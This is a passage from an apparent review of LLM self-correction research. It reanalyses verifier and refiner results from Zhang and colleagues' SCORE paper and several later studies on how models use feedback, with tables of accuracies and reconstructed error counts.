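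| Solver | Benchmark | First answer | No training | Self-verifier | GPT-4 | Gold labels | Captured by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | GSM8K | 37.2 | 36.9 | 37.5 | 41.4 | 46.0 | 48% |
| Llama 2 | MATH (easy) | 23.8 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 26.5 | 31.5 | 35% |
| Llama 2 | CommonsenseQA | 69.7 | 62.2 | 69.7 | 72.4 | 86.2 | 16% |
| Llama 2 | QASC | 65.9 | 63.3 | 65.6 | 68.1 | 78.0 | 18% |
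| Llama 2 | RiddleSense | 57.6 | 55.2 | 57.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 52% |
| Gemma | GSM8K | 36.3 | 36.3 | 36.7 | 42.5 | 47.4 | 56% |
| Gemma | MATH (easy) | 27.1 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 39.2 | 44.2 | 71% |
| Gemma | CommonsenseQA | 67.2 | 65.4 | 67.5 | 75.0 | 85.4 | 43% |
| Gemma | QASC | 65.0 | 65.1 | 65.2 | 72.8 | 77.3 | 63% |
| Gemma | RiddleSense | 57.1 | 55.3 | 56.8 | 64.9 | 72.7 | 50% |

GPT-4's verdicts raised accuracy in all ten rows, by 6.3 points on average. Gold labels raised it by 13.8 points, so GPT-4 achieved a little under half of the possible gain. The self-verifier made almost no difference, with changes ranging from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.4. On GSM8K, its gain for Llama 2 was about four problems out of 1,319.

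The paper's introduction reports an average improvement of 14.6% with GPT-4. This is the average of ten relative gains, each calculated by dividing the gain in accuracy by the solver's starting accuracy. In percentage points, the average gain is 6.3. One result raises the relative average. Gemma gained 12.1 points on the MATH problems from a starting accuracy of 27.1%, which is a relative gain of 45% but amounts to 22 more problems solved out of 181. The other nine relative gains average 11.2%.

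For Llama 2, untrained self-correction did worst on CommonsenseQA, where it lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. Llama 2 flagged 17.5% of its own solutions as wrong, but judging from the published figures, about three in five of those were correct. Flagging solutions at random would have been only slightly worse, since 70% of all its solutions were correct.

The refiners generalized better to unfamiliar benchmarks than the self-verifiers did. On MATH, refinement with gold labels raised Llama 2's score by 7.7 points and Gemma's by 17.1, although both refiners were trained only on GSM8K. Refinement with the self-verifiers, also trained on GSM8K, improved neither model's score.

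Gemma gained more from SCORE than Llama 2 on both mathematics benchmarks, despite training on less than a third as many GSM8K critiques. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that Gemma learns self-correction more effectively. Gemma's filters may also have been stricter in effect and left better examples, and the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

### Where GPT-4 lost ground to the answer key

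Llama 2 scored 41.4% on GSM8K with GPT-4's verdicts and 46.0% with the gold labels. The reconstructed counts of GPT-4's verdicts let us estimate, to within a few problems, how much of the difference came from false alarms and how much from missed errors.

By that reconstruction, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 75 of the 491 correct solutions and missed 68 of the 828 wrong ones. After revision, 15.6% of the 835 solutions it flagged, or 130, had the right answer. Adding the 416 correct solutions that GPT-4 accepted gives 546 correct answers, which matches the published accuracy of 41.4%.

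The counts also match Zhang and colleagues' description of their verdict breakdown, in which GPT-4 accepts fewer wrong solutions than the self-verifier, and revision corrects more answers than it makes wrong. The published rates imply that the self-verifier accepted about 600 of the 828 wrong solutions.

The 130 right answers include both wrong solutions that the refiner fixed and correct solutions that stayed correct after revision. With gold labels, the refiner fixed 116 of the 828 wrong solutions, or 14.0%. If the 68 wrong solutions that GPT-4 missed were as fixable as the rest, they account for about 10 of those fixes, which leaves about 106 among the solutions it flagged. The other 24 or so right answers would then be correct solutions that stayed correct, and the refiner would have broken about 51 of the 75 correct solutions that GPT-4 flagged.

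| | Number of solutions |
|---|---|
| Correct at the start | 491 |
| Wrong, flagged and fixed | +106 |
| Correct, flagged and broken | −51 |
| Correct after revision with GPT-4 | 546 |
| Spared if GPT-4 had raised no false alarms | +51 |
| Fixed if GPT-4 had missed nothing | +10 |
| Correct after revision with gold labels | 607 |

So false alarms account for 51 of the 61 answers in the gap between GPT-4 and the answer key, although GPT-4 made about as many misses as false alarms. Misses had little effect because the refiner would usually have failed to fix those solutions anyway, whereas a false alarm usually led to the loss of a correct answer.

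The assumption about the missed errors probably isn't quite right, but it would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. For misses to account for half the gap, the refiner would have to be able to fix about 45% of the errors GPT-4 missed, three times its average rate. There is slight evidence of a difference in that direction. Of the roughly 228 wrong solutions the self-verifier flagged, at most 27 (12%) were right after refinement, so the errors it caught may have been slightly harder to fix than average. But even if the refiner could fix the errors GPT-4 missed twice as often as the others, false alarms would still explain more than two thirds of the gap.

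Zhang and colleagues published the same rates for Gemma and for CommonsenseQA, so the reconstruction works there too. It matches the published F1 scores in all four cases. Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| | Llama 2, GSM8K | Gemma, GSM8K | Llama 2, CommonsenseQA | Gemma, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions flagged (d) | 92% | 92% | 85% | 85% |
| Correct solutions flagged (f) | 15% | 13% | 19% | 16% |
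| Flagged wrong solutions fixed (g) | 14% | 17% | 54% | 56% |
| Flagged correct solutions broken (b) | 68% | 86% | 85% | 70% |
| Points lost to false alarms | 3.9 | 4.0 | 11.2 | 7.6 |
| Points lost to missed errors | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Total gap to gold labels | 4.6 | 4.9 | 13.8 | 10.4 |

False alarms make up between 73% and 84% of the gap. On CommonsenseQA, they make up most of it with or without the assumption. GPT-4 missed Llama 2's errors on fewer than 5% of all questions, so even if a refiner could fix every one of those errors, false alarms would still account for about nine of the 13.8 points.

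The table also shows why Gemma gained more than Llama 2 on CommonsenseQA with GPT-4 as verifier (7.8 points against 2.7), although their gains with gold labels were similar (18.2 and 16.5). The two models had nearly equal fix rates, but GPT-4 flagged more correct answers from Llama 2, and Llama 2's refiner changed a larger share of those to wrong answers. With gold labels alone, the two refiners would have seemed about equally good.

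The break rates are high everywhere, as one would expect of a refiner trained only on faulty solutions. But SCORE's training may not be the only cause. Without any such training, Llama 2 also broke at least two thirds of the correct CommonsenseQA answers that it flagged and revised. Chat models seem inclined to find a fault when told to look for one.

An answer is lost only when GPT-4 flags a correct solution and the refiner then changes its answer to a wrong one. Either a verifier with no false alarms or a refiner that recognised correct solutions and repeated their answers would have saved the 51 answers. Such a refiner would have brought Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K from 41.4% to about 45.3% with GPT-4's verdicts unchanged. Zhang and colleagues didn't try adding correct solutions to the refiner's training data.

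Rejecting correct answers can also hold back a model that learns from its own verdicts. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters judged 100 solutions, half of them correct, and recognised only 52% of the correct ones. Each correct solution it rejected was a good example lost from its training. After a round of such training, its overall accuracy as a judge rose from 55% to 72%, mostly because it spotted 82% of wrong solutions, up from 58%. It still recognised only 62% of correct ones.

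### A better solver and a worse verifier

Zhang and colleagues repeated the GSM8K experiment with a stronger starting model. They first retrained Llama 2 on its own solutions that had reached the right answer (*rejection-sampling fine-tuning*). This alone raised its accuracy from 37.2% to 42.7%, a larger gain than the original model had made with GPT-4 as verifier. They then collected new mistakes from the retrained model and trained a refiner on them, reasoning that the easier errors were gone and the refiner should train on those that remained.

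This time they also tried GPT-3.5 as a verifier, both with a single judgement per solution and with ten judgements combined.

| Verifier | Verifier's F1 | Final accuracy (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-verifier | 47.3 | 42.8 | +0.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.7 | 31.5 | −11.2 |
| GPT-3.5, ten judgements | 63.6 | 38.1 | −4.6 |
| GPT-4 | 89.2 | 46.3 | +3.6 |
| Gold labels | 100.0 | 51.4 | +8.7 |

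The paper's text gives 45.1% for GPT-4, while the table gives 46.3%. The table is more likely to be right, since 42.7 plus the stated gain of 3.6 is 46.3. The 45.1 may have been copied by mistake from a separate table, where it is the score of a different set-up on the development problems.

GPT-3.5 was much larger and more capable than Llama 2, and its F1 was well above the self-verifier's. Yet with GPT-3.5 as verifier, the system ended up with over a quarter fewer correct answers. The refiner fixed about 115 problems when given gold labels, so GPT-3.5 can't have led to more fixes than that. The net loss was about 148 problems, so the refiner must have broken at least that many of the 563 correct solutions, all after GPT-3.5 flagged them. If the refiner broke flagged correct solutions about as often as in the first GSM8K experiment, GPT-3.5 flagged between half and two thirds of all the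 correct ones.

The self-verifier avoided this because the researchers had tuned its threshold. When the classifier is weak and the refiner breaks most correct solutions, the best threshold flags very few solutions. GPT-3.5's single verdicts had no threshold to tune. Combining ten judgements raised its F1 by only four points but cut the loss in accuracy by more than half, so F1 is again a poor guide to how a verifier will affect accuracy.

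An off-the-shelf verifier therefore won't necessarily help just because it is a strong model. In this experiment, using a verifier one generation older than GPT-4 gave worse results than using none.

### Testing the claim that the verifier is the bottleneck

One of Zhang and colleagues' main findings is that self-correction is "largely bottlenecked by the verifier rather than the refiner". Their main evidence is that the same refiner gave different results with different verifiers. For Llama 2 on GSM8K, accuracy was 37.5% with the self-verifier, 41.4% with GPT-4 and 46.0% with gold labels.

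Two further experiments support these findings. In one, refiners were trained on random subsets of Llama 2's 14,499 critiques. More training data raised accuracy when GPT-4 or the gold labels were used to choose which solutions to revise, but made no difference with the weaker self-verifier.

The other experiment compared four ways of training the refiner, again with Llama 2, on GSM8K development problems where it started at 39.4%.

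| The critique covers | Critique and correction by | Self-verifier (%) | Gold labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first wrong step | One model | 40.2 | 49.5 |
| The first wrong step | Two models | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| Every step | One model | 39.6 | 46.4 |
| Every step | Two models | 39.9 | 47.0 |

With gold labels, the best and worst refiners were 5.9 points apart. With the self-verifier, the spread shrank to 0.8, and the refiner with the second-highest ceiling was barely distinguishable from the one with the lowest. Someone who had only the self-verifier to test with could easily have picked the wrong design. (The results don't quite support the paper's general advice to use one model and to criticise only the first wrong step. Each choice helped only in combination with the other.)

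So the claim holds for the 8.5-point gap between the self-verifier and the gold labels, because only the verifier changed between those two results. It does not follow that the verifier was Llama 2's main limitation. Gold labels made verification perfect, yet 54% of the final answers were still wrong. The refiner received all 828 wrong solutions and failed to correct 712 of them.

With gold labels, the untrained refiner raised Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K from 37.2% to 39.7%, a gain of 2.5 points. Training the refiner raised the ceiling by another 6.3 points for Llama 2 and by 9.7 for Gemma. If the researchers had started with perfect verification and varied only the refiner, they could have concluded that the refiner was the bottleneck.

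In the one-round equation, repairs depend on the detection rate multiplied by the fix rate, so improving either rate adds more repairs when the other is high. The reconstructed counts show where each improvement would have helped Llama 2 on GSM8K.

| Starting point | Improvement | Approximate gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-verifier (37.5%) | Double the fix rate | 2 at most |
| Self-verifier (37.5%) | Replace the verifier with GPT-4 | 3.9 |
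| Self-verifier (37.5%) | Replace the verifier with gold labels | 8.5 |
| GPT-4 (41.4%) | Double the fix rate | 8 |
| GPT-4 (41.4%) | Replace the verifier with gold labels | 4.6 |

When the models verified their own solutions, improving verification clearly mattered more than improving the fix rate. But with GPT-4 as the verifier, doubling the fix rate from 14% to 28% would have helped more than making verification perfect. GPT-4 already caught 92% of the errors, so a perfect verifier would mainly have kept correct solutions from being changed into wrong ones.

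Doubling a fix rate may be harder than improving a verifier. The data experiment suggests this, since accuracy stopped rising after about 10,000 critiques, roughly three quarters of what Llama 2 had produced. More critiques of the same kind would probably not have raised the ceiling. Starting from the retrained solver's parameters instead of the original ones lowered the ceiling on the development problems from 53.3% to 52.3%.

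On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the refiner fixed between a third and just over half of the wrong answers when it had gold labels, partly because a verdict of "wrong" rules out an option. Verification errors therefore reduced accuracy more on these benchmarks. On CommonsenseQA, replacing GPT-4's verdicts with gold labels raised Llama 2's accuracy by 13.8 points, leaving only 13.8% of its answers wrong.

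### How far the numbers carry over

All the models in the experiment are now old, and the solvers were weak even on grade-school problems. The gain from refinement depends on the solver's initial accuracy. With GPT-4 as the verifier on GSM8K, refinement fixed 12.8% of Llama 2's wrong solutions and broke 10.4% of its correct ones. At those rates, refinement would lower accuracy for any solver that started above about 55%. Llama 3 8B, which Yang and colleagues measured at 71.0% on GSM8K in 2024, would lose almost four points. A newer refiner and verifier would have different rates, so these figures don't predict results for current models, but we also can't assume that current models would show the same six-point gain.

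The break-even point for Llama 2 on CommonsenseQA was about 74%, not far above its starting accuracy of 69.7%. This is why it gained only 2.7 points there, even though the refiner fixed more than half of the errors it received. The gain is also only borderline statistically significant, because it is the small difference between the 13.9% of all answers that the refiner fixed and the 11.2% that it broke.

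The MATH results deserve the least weight. The 181 easy problems come from only four subject areas and have plain numbers as answers, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would do on the rest of MATH. Each problem is worth 0.55 points, and Llama 2's gain with GPT-4 comes from five of them.

The models always chose the most likely next word (*greedy decoding*), so each problem had only one first attempt and one revision, and the tables contain no repeated runs to show how much the results vary. A second, independent attempt might often have succeeded where the first failed, and on GSM8K, choosing among ten sampled solutions helped Llama 2 more than GPT-4's verdicts did.

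The paper also doesn't give the cost of using GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues report that with the self-verifier and refiner, Llama 2 took only 1.3 times as long per question and Gemma 1.4 times, because the self-verifier is fast and flags few solutions. With GPT-4 as the verifier, Llama 2's refiner ran on 63% of GSM8K problems instead of 19%, and every problem needed a call to a much larger model.

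## When the refiner sets the limit

A wrong answer stays wrong if the refiner can't repair it, even when the verifier correctly flags it. With gold labels used to select which solutions to revise, Llama 2's trained refiner still failed to correct 86% of the model's wrong GSM8K solutions. Later studies tested this directly by giving models reliable feedback and counting the errors that remained.

### Why a flagged error can survive

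The refiner may lack the knowledge or skill to solve the problem. A model that can't multiply in base 16 will probably give another wrong product each time the verifier rejects the last one. The feedback may also lack detail. If a solution has eight steps, being told only that it is "wrong" doesn't help the refiner locate the mistake. Or the refiner may fail to act on adequate feedback, for example by repeating the answer the verifier just rejected.

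The three causes have different remedies: a more capable refiner for missing skill, a verifier that explains its judgments for thin feedback, and training or some way of forcing a new answer for failure to act on feedback. The final answer is wrong in all three cases, so researchers need experiments to tell them apart. If the refiner corrects its answer after a fuller explanation, the earlier feedback was too thin. If it picks a rejected option again on a multiple-choice question, it has failed to act on the feedback, because picking a different option requires no knowledge.

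### Ten rounds of reliable feedback

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave five models up to ten chances to correct each wrong answer. The models were Llama 3.3 (70B), Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The study checked each answer against an answer key, so verification was perfect. On each new attempt, the solver saw all its earlier answers and the feedback on them.

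The nine tasks were AIME 2024, MATH-500, GPQA, two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA), two multiple-choice tests covering many subjects (MMLU and MMLU Pro), and two kinds of five-digit multiplication (one ordinary and one using base-16 rules).

The researchers compared three kinds of feedback:

- a bare statement that the answer was wrong
- comments that the solver wrote on its own attempt after seeing the correct answer, along with a worked solution if the dataset had one
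- comments by GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, which saw the same information

In the paper's example, Michael has 58 golf balls and loses 23 on Tuesday and 2 on Wednesday. The solver correctly gets 35 after Tuesday but then subtracts the 2 from 58. The feedback is to subtract the 2 from 35 instead. A filter hid the final answer in case the feedback revealed it.

Richer feedback helped a great deal. With GPT-4.1 mini's comments, Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems, 26.7 points more than with the bare verdict. That is 22 of the 30 problems instead of 14. Scout gained 33.3 points on AIME and Llama 3.3 gained 26.7. On GPQA, the three models gained between 6.6 and 13.1 points. The verdicts were the same in both conditions, so these gains came entirely from what the feedback said beyond "wrong". (The researchers did not run this comparison on the Claude models because of the cost.)

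Even with the best feedback, every solver levelled off below its target accuracy. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. After ten rounds, the best solvers were still 15 to 25 points below target on AIME and 3 to 8 below on GPQA. On base-16 multiplication, no model got above 20%.

The target is the accuracy of an ideal model that makes full use of the feedback it receives. It appears to depend on classifying the remaining errors as avoidable, if the solver failed to follow good feedback, or unavoidable, if they were caused by bad feedback. For instance, the target for base-16 multiplication is lower because the feedback was often faulty. If the target is calculated this way, a solver with even one avoidable error must fall below it, so only the size of the gap is informative.

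The researchers used o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to classify the errors from the record of each problem that the Claude models never solved. It chose among six labels, including wrong or vague feedback, failure to follow the feedback, and a problem too complicated for the model. The table shows the share of unsolved problems that o4-mini attributed to failure to follow feedback, which the researchers call *feedback resistance*.

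| Benchmark | Claude 3.7 (%) | Claude 3.7 with extended thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPQA | 100.0 | 85.7 |
| TriviaQA | 72.4 | 71.7 |
| MMLU Pro | 64.6 | 62.8 |

Poor feedback caused most of the other failures. Two human annotators checked a sample of o4-mini's labels and agreed with 96% of them. The AIME figures are based on only a handful of problems.

### Resistance or inability?

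It is hard to tell from these records whether a model ignored a hint or couldn't use it. One problem was to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the center than to any corner. Llama 4 Scout answered 1/4, assuming that the region of such points is a smaller rectangle. The feedback explained that the region is bounded by slanting lines, the perpendicular bisectors of the segments from the center to the corners. Scout's next response stated a revised understanding and described the bisectors correctly, but again gave 1/4. Each bisector cuts a quarter of the rectangle in half, so the answer is 1/2. Scout may have ignored the feedback, or it may have been unable to do the geometry.

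More than 95% of the time, the models said that they understood the feedback and had updated their beliefs. Such statements are evidently poor predictors of what a model will do next.

Another of the paper's examples of resistance may not be an error. The question asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution (the Green Revolution). Scout chose wheat and kept that answer after feedback that vaguely hinted at another cereal. Historians usually trace the Green Revolution to wheat breeding in Mexico, so the answer key is doubtful, and if it is wrong, Scout was right to resist the feedback.

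The paper also has data that help separate missing knowledge from the other causes. The researchers had Llama 3.3 answer each question 100 times, grouped the questions by how often it succeeded, and recorded accuracy before and after feedback. The counts below, calculated from those published rates, compare questions the model almost never got right on its own with all the others.

| Benchmark | Errors repaired, questions solved at most 10% of the time | Errors repaired, all other questions |
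|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 45 of 56 (80%) | 27 of 34 (79%) |
| TriviaQA | 87 of 117 (74%) | 14 of 19 (74%) |
| Five-digit multiplication | 245 of 342 (72%) | 36 of 47 (77%) |
| MMLU Pro | 157 of 235 (67%) | 119 of 144 (83%) |

Missing knowledge does not seem to be the main obstacle, since it should make the repair rate much lower in the first column. The rate is much lower there only for MMLU Pro, and even on that benchmark the model repaired two thirds of the errors. Feedback written with access to the answer can apparently supply much of what the model lacks. A bare verdict cannot, so missing knowledge probably matters much more when the refiner receives nothing else.

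The GPQA results clearly show a solver failing to act on feedback. Each question has four options, so a solver that never repeated a rejected answer would be right by its fourth attempt. With the bare verdict, Maverick reached only 85.9% accuracy after ten rounds. On about one question in seven, it must have kept returning to options it could see had been rejected. The researchers found the same pattern on the other multiple-choice tests, where models often stuck to one or two options.

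Most of the other explanations they tested had little support. Longer calculations were not harder to correct, since Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit. On PopQA, a topic's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, made no consistent difference. The three Llama models also didn't generally fail on the same questions. All three failed on only 6.9% of the GPQA questions that at least one of them never solved. AIME is a partial exception, because all three failed on 5 of the 14 problems that at least one of them never solved.

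One measure of a model's confidence, *semantic entropy*, predicted how much the model would improve. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers repeatedly. Another measure, the average probability the model assigned to the words of its first answer, did not predict improvement. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that models resist correction when they are confident. A simpler explanation is that a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is likely to give it again, whatever text comes before the question.

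Forcing the model to vary its answers helped somewhat. Choosing words more randomly did little by itself. The researchers then had the model write 25 answers per round and discarded any it had already tried. This raised accuracy on both multiple-choice and open questions, but not to the target. On multiple-choice questions, part of the gain comes from ruling out options already tried.

### Identical drafts and exact feedback

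Faulty comments from GPT-4.1 mini account for some of the errors in that study. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, avoided the problem by choosing tasks that a program can check completely. In one task, the model had to write a text that had an exact number of words and included certain phrases. After each draft, the program reported the current length, the target, how many words to add or remove, and any missing phrases. The other tasks set rules about particular words and about the number or length of sentences. Each of the 19 models could revise its draft up to eight times.

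Average success over the three kinds of task ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Model size did not reliably predict success, since Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8% and Qwen3 32B averaged 56.0%.

A model that writes better first drafts has less to fix, so the researchers also had different models revise the same drafts for 240 of the exact-length tasks. The table gives the share of tasks each model completed.

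| Other model | Llama's drafts, revised by Llama (%) | Llama's drafts, revised by the other model (%) | Other model's drafts, revised by Llama (%) | Other model's drafts, revised by itself (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 76.2 | 17.1 | 84.6 | 15.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.2 | 33.8 | 81.2 | 25.4 |
| GLM-4 9B | 76.2 | 12.9 | 85.4 | 8.3 |

With the same draft, verifier and rules for the verifier's reports, changing the refiner changed the success rate by 42 to 77 points. This is very direct evidence that the refiner set the limit.

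Some models hardly responded to the size of the requested change. In a test of single revisions, Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change in length was zero for every request, from cutting 10 words to adding 20. Qwen3 32B sometimes cut too many words and added too few. Models also got stuck, repeating an earlier draft exactly in 79% to 90% of failed runs, depending on the kind of task.

Hiding the earlier conversation was one way to break the repetition. The researchers took cases in which a model had begun to repeat itself and continued each from the same draft and report, once with the history and once without. Without it, Llama 3.1 8B was 42.2 percentage points more likely to write something new on the next revision, and GLM-4 9B was 49.2 points more likely. But final success rose by only 10.8 points for Llama, to 21.7%, and 5.0 points for GLM, to 8.3%. For other models and tasks, hiding the history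 sometimes made repetition more common.

A new draft is therefore not necessarily better. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) found the same with research abstracts that a model had polished until they hardly changed any more. Feedback that did not fit the abstract changed the text almost as much as targeted feedback (0.43 against 0.54 on the paper's scale), but only targeted feedback moved it noticeably in a useful direction.

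The exact-length task requires almost no knowledge and the feedback is complete, so the failure lies with the refiner. Either the models fail to act on the feedback, or they lack the skill of counting words as they write. The result does not transfer directly to mathematics, because stating exactly what to change in a wrong solution requires more or less solving the problem.

### Weak and strong refiners

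Better feedback may help weak and strong refiners by different amounts. In *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*, Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026) studied edits to drawings written in TikZ, a language that describes diagrams as code. A typical instruction might be to remove a shark's teeth. One model edits the code, a verifier scores and comments on the result, and the first model tries again, for up to five steps. Eight people rated the edited drawings, and only the top rating counted as correct.

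The weak editor, Qwen3-VL 30B, got 20 to 24 of the 100 edits right at first, while the strong one, Gemini 3 Flash, got about 75.

| Feedback | Correct edits by Qwen | Correct edits by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 20–24 | About 75 |
| A fixed sentence saying the edit was not applied | 28–30 | Below the first attempt |
| Scores and comments from Gemini | 33–36 | 2 to 5 more than at first |
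| Scores based on known correct drawings, no comments | 28–30 | Up to 85 |

The fixed sentence has the same effect as flagging every solution. It helped Qwen, which had few correct edits to lose, and harmed Gemini, which had many, as the break-even condition predicts. Qwen made about five more correct edits with Gemini's comments than with the fixed sentence. Accurate scores helped Gemini more than comments did, because they stopped the process when an edit was right and let it continue when it wasn't.

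Gemini thus helped the weak editor more than the strong one, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Gemini was judging the work of a weaker model, Qwen, in the first case and its own work in the second. The study had no commenting verifier stronger than Gemini, so it doesn't show that a strong editor has little to gain from good comments.

Reux and colleagues also read 138 examples of feedback and the edits that followed. Most edits left the quality of the drawing unchanged. Often the editor did not act on the feedback or made changes with no visible effect, such as adding comments to the code, and this happened mainly with Qwen. When an edit produced a perfect drawing, the feedback generally identified the problem precisely, explained what to do, covered every fault and kept to the original instruction. The same system therefore produced both thin feedback and edits that did not act on the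 feedback given.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compares a small refiner with a large one more directly. The researchers took good answers to 500 difficult requests and had a model plant errors in them. In one example, the model removed a condition from a database command, so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 Flash then tried to improve the answers, with and without a simulated user's comment on the error. The researchers repeated the test with comments from real conversations. A stronger model judged whether each revision had dealt with the problem.

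| Refiner | Errors | Fixed without feedback (%) | Fixed with feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Planted | 42.7 | 77.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Planted | 86.3 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | From real conversations | 26 | 53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | From real conversations | 70 | 89 |

The small model gained far more points from feedback, partly because it had more left to fix. Feedback reduced its unresolved planted errors by 61%, close to the large model's 68%. With real comments, the reductions were 36% for the small model and 63% for the large one, which suggests that the small model made poorer use of them. In both tests, the small model with feedback still did worse than the large one without it. If the large model can be run on every answer, it may be better to have it rewrite the answers than comment on them.

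The results on real conversations are less reliable because the judge's verdicts agreed only weakly with those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was good on the planted errors, at 0.81, but every answer in that test needed revision, so it does not measure how often either model would spoil a correct answer.

### What each position predicts

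Zhang and colleagues held that the verifier is the bottleneck, while *Feedback Friction* and *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* attribute more of the limit to the refiner. The two positions imply different results when only one part of the system improves.

| The only improvement | Prediction if the verifier is the limit | Prediction if the refiner is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate verdicts | A large gain | A small gain, even with gold labels |
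| A better refiner | A small gain, because missed errors and false alarms remain | A large gain with the existing verdicts |
| Fuller comments, same verdicts | A small gain | A large gain if the old feedback was too thin, and a small one if the refiner can't use it |

Each position fits some of the evidence. As the verifier-limited position predicts, more training data for Llama 2's refiner made no difference while Llama 2's own weak classifier chose what to revise. Gemini's gain of about ten edits from accurate scores also fits that position. The refiner-limited position explains why Llama 3.1 8B, given equally exact reports, could complete so many drafts that other models could not. Maverick's 26.7-point gain on AIME also fits this position, because the verdicts were already perfect and only the comments improved.

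The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because each study's design favored one conclusion. *Feedback Friction* used an answer key for every verdict, so it could not have found that verdicts set the limit. Zhang and colleagues based their conclusion on comparisons that kept the refiner the same, so the differences had to come from the verifier.

A fairer test is to separate the errors left after a round by cause. Those that would remain even with gold labels are due to the refiner, and the rest are due to wrong verdicts. With GPT-4 as verifier, Llama 2 had 58.6% of GSM8K problems wrong after refinement, and 54.0 points of that would have remained with gold labels, so the refiner was the main limit. On CommonsenseQA, it had 27.6% wrong, and exactly half of that would have remained, so the refiner and the verifier limited the result equally.

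When a much stronger model verifies a small model's solutions, the refiner usually sets the limit, at least on problems that are easy for the verifier. The verifier is more likely to be the limit when the solver is strong, because a strong solver's errors are harder to detect and it has more correct answers that refinement could make wrong.

The two limits are also related. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash choose between two of the small model's revisions, one that fixed the planted error and one that didn't. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error without help, and 72.2% when it had needed feedback. If the same model checks and rewrites, it will tend to do both badly on the same problems.

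### Verdicts and critiques have different ceilings

A verifier can be better because its verdicts are more accurate or because its comments are more useful. Zhang and colleagues measured their oracle ceiling using verdicts alone, so it doesn't apply when the verifier also sends a critique.

Maverick's results show how misleading the wrong ceiling can be. It solved 14 AIME problems in up to ten rounds with perfect verdicts and no comments, and 22 with comments. If it had solved 9 on the first attempt, the verdict-only ceiling would allow a gain of 5 problems, and the gain of 13 with comments would be 260% of that. A share above 100% would only mean that the ceiling came from a different system, one without comments.

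Let g and b be the fix and break rates with a bare verdict, and g′ and b′ the rates with a critique. If the verdicts stay the same, adding the critique changes final accuracy by:

(1 − a)·d·(g′ − g) − a·f·(b′ − b)

The first term is the benefit of explaining real errors. The second is the harm done if critiques of correct solutions lead the refiner to break more of them. Suppose a solver has 90% accuracy and a verifier flags 90% of its wrong solutions and 10% of its correct ones. If critiques raise the fix rate from 15% to 40%, the extra repairs add about 2.3 points of accuracy. If they also raise the break rate from 60% to 90%, the extra damage removes 2.7 points, so the critiques lower accuracy by almost half a point overall. For a solver with 40% accuracy, the same changes would add 13.5 points and remove 1.2.

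*Feedback Friction* does not estimate the break rate, because its solvers never received feedback on a correct answer. Its critics also knew the answers and often had a full worked solution, and the filter removed little more than the final result. Some of Maverick's gain may therefore come from following a solution that the critic had paraphrased. In actual use, a strong model would have to find the error itself, and its critiques would probably be worse.

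An experiment would need four conditions to separate these effects. Verdicts would come from either the strong model or gold labels, and each source would be tested with and without the strong model's critique. The strong model would have to write its critiques without seeing the gold labels. Comparing the two verdict sources, with critiques present in both or absent from both, would show how much wrong verdicts reduce the gain from refinement. Adding critiques to the gold-label condition would show how much they raise the ceiling.

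## Other ways to spend the strong model or the labels

Anyone able to call GPT-4 on every problem would get far more correct answers by having it solve the problems than by having it verify Llama 2's solutions. Huang and colleagues measured GPT-4's accuracy at 95.5% on 200 GSM8K problems, while Llama 2 reached only 41.4% with GPT-4 as its verifier.

### When checking is worth more than answering

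The objection doesn't affect the experiment as a measurement, since Zhang and colleagues wanted to know what the small model could repair when told only whether its solution was correct. But that doesn't justify deploying such a system.

One practical argument for using a strong model as a verifier is that checking can take less compute than solving, since a verdict can be much shorter than a solution. How much less it must take depends on the gap between the two models. Suppose a verdict takes a fraction c of the compute of a full GPT-4 solution. With the compute needed to check every GSM8K problem, GPT-4 could instead have answered a random share c of them. Expected accuracy on those problems would have risen by 58 points, from Llama 2's 37.2 to GPT-4's 95.5. Checking raised the overall score by 4.2 points, so it was the better use of GPT-4 only if c was below about 7%. A one-word verdict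 might take that little compute to write, but GPT-4 also had to read the examples, the question and the solution.

Zhou and colleagues measured the cost of checking in a case study with GPT-4o and a much better small solver, Qwen3-4B. They used 181 math problems that their models solved an average of 70% to 80% of the time.

| Who solves | Who checks | Accuracy (%) | GPT-4o tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
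| Qwen3-4B | Nobody | 93.8 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Nobody | 95.2 | 482 |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-4o | 95.4 | 193 |

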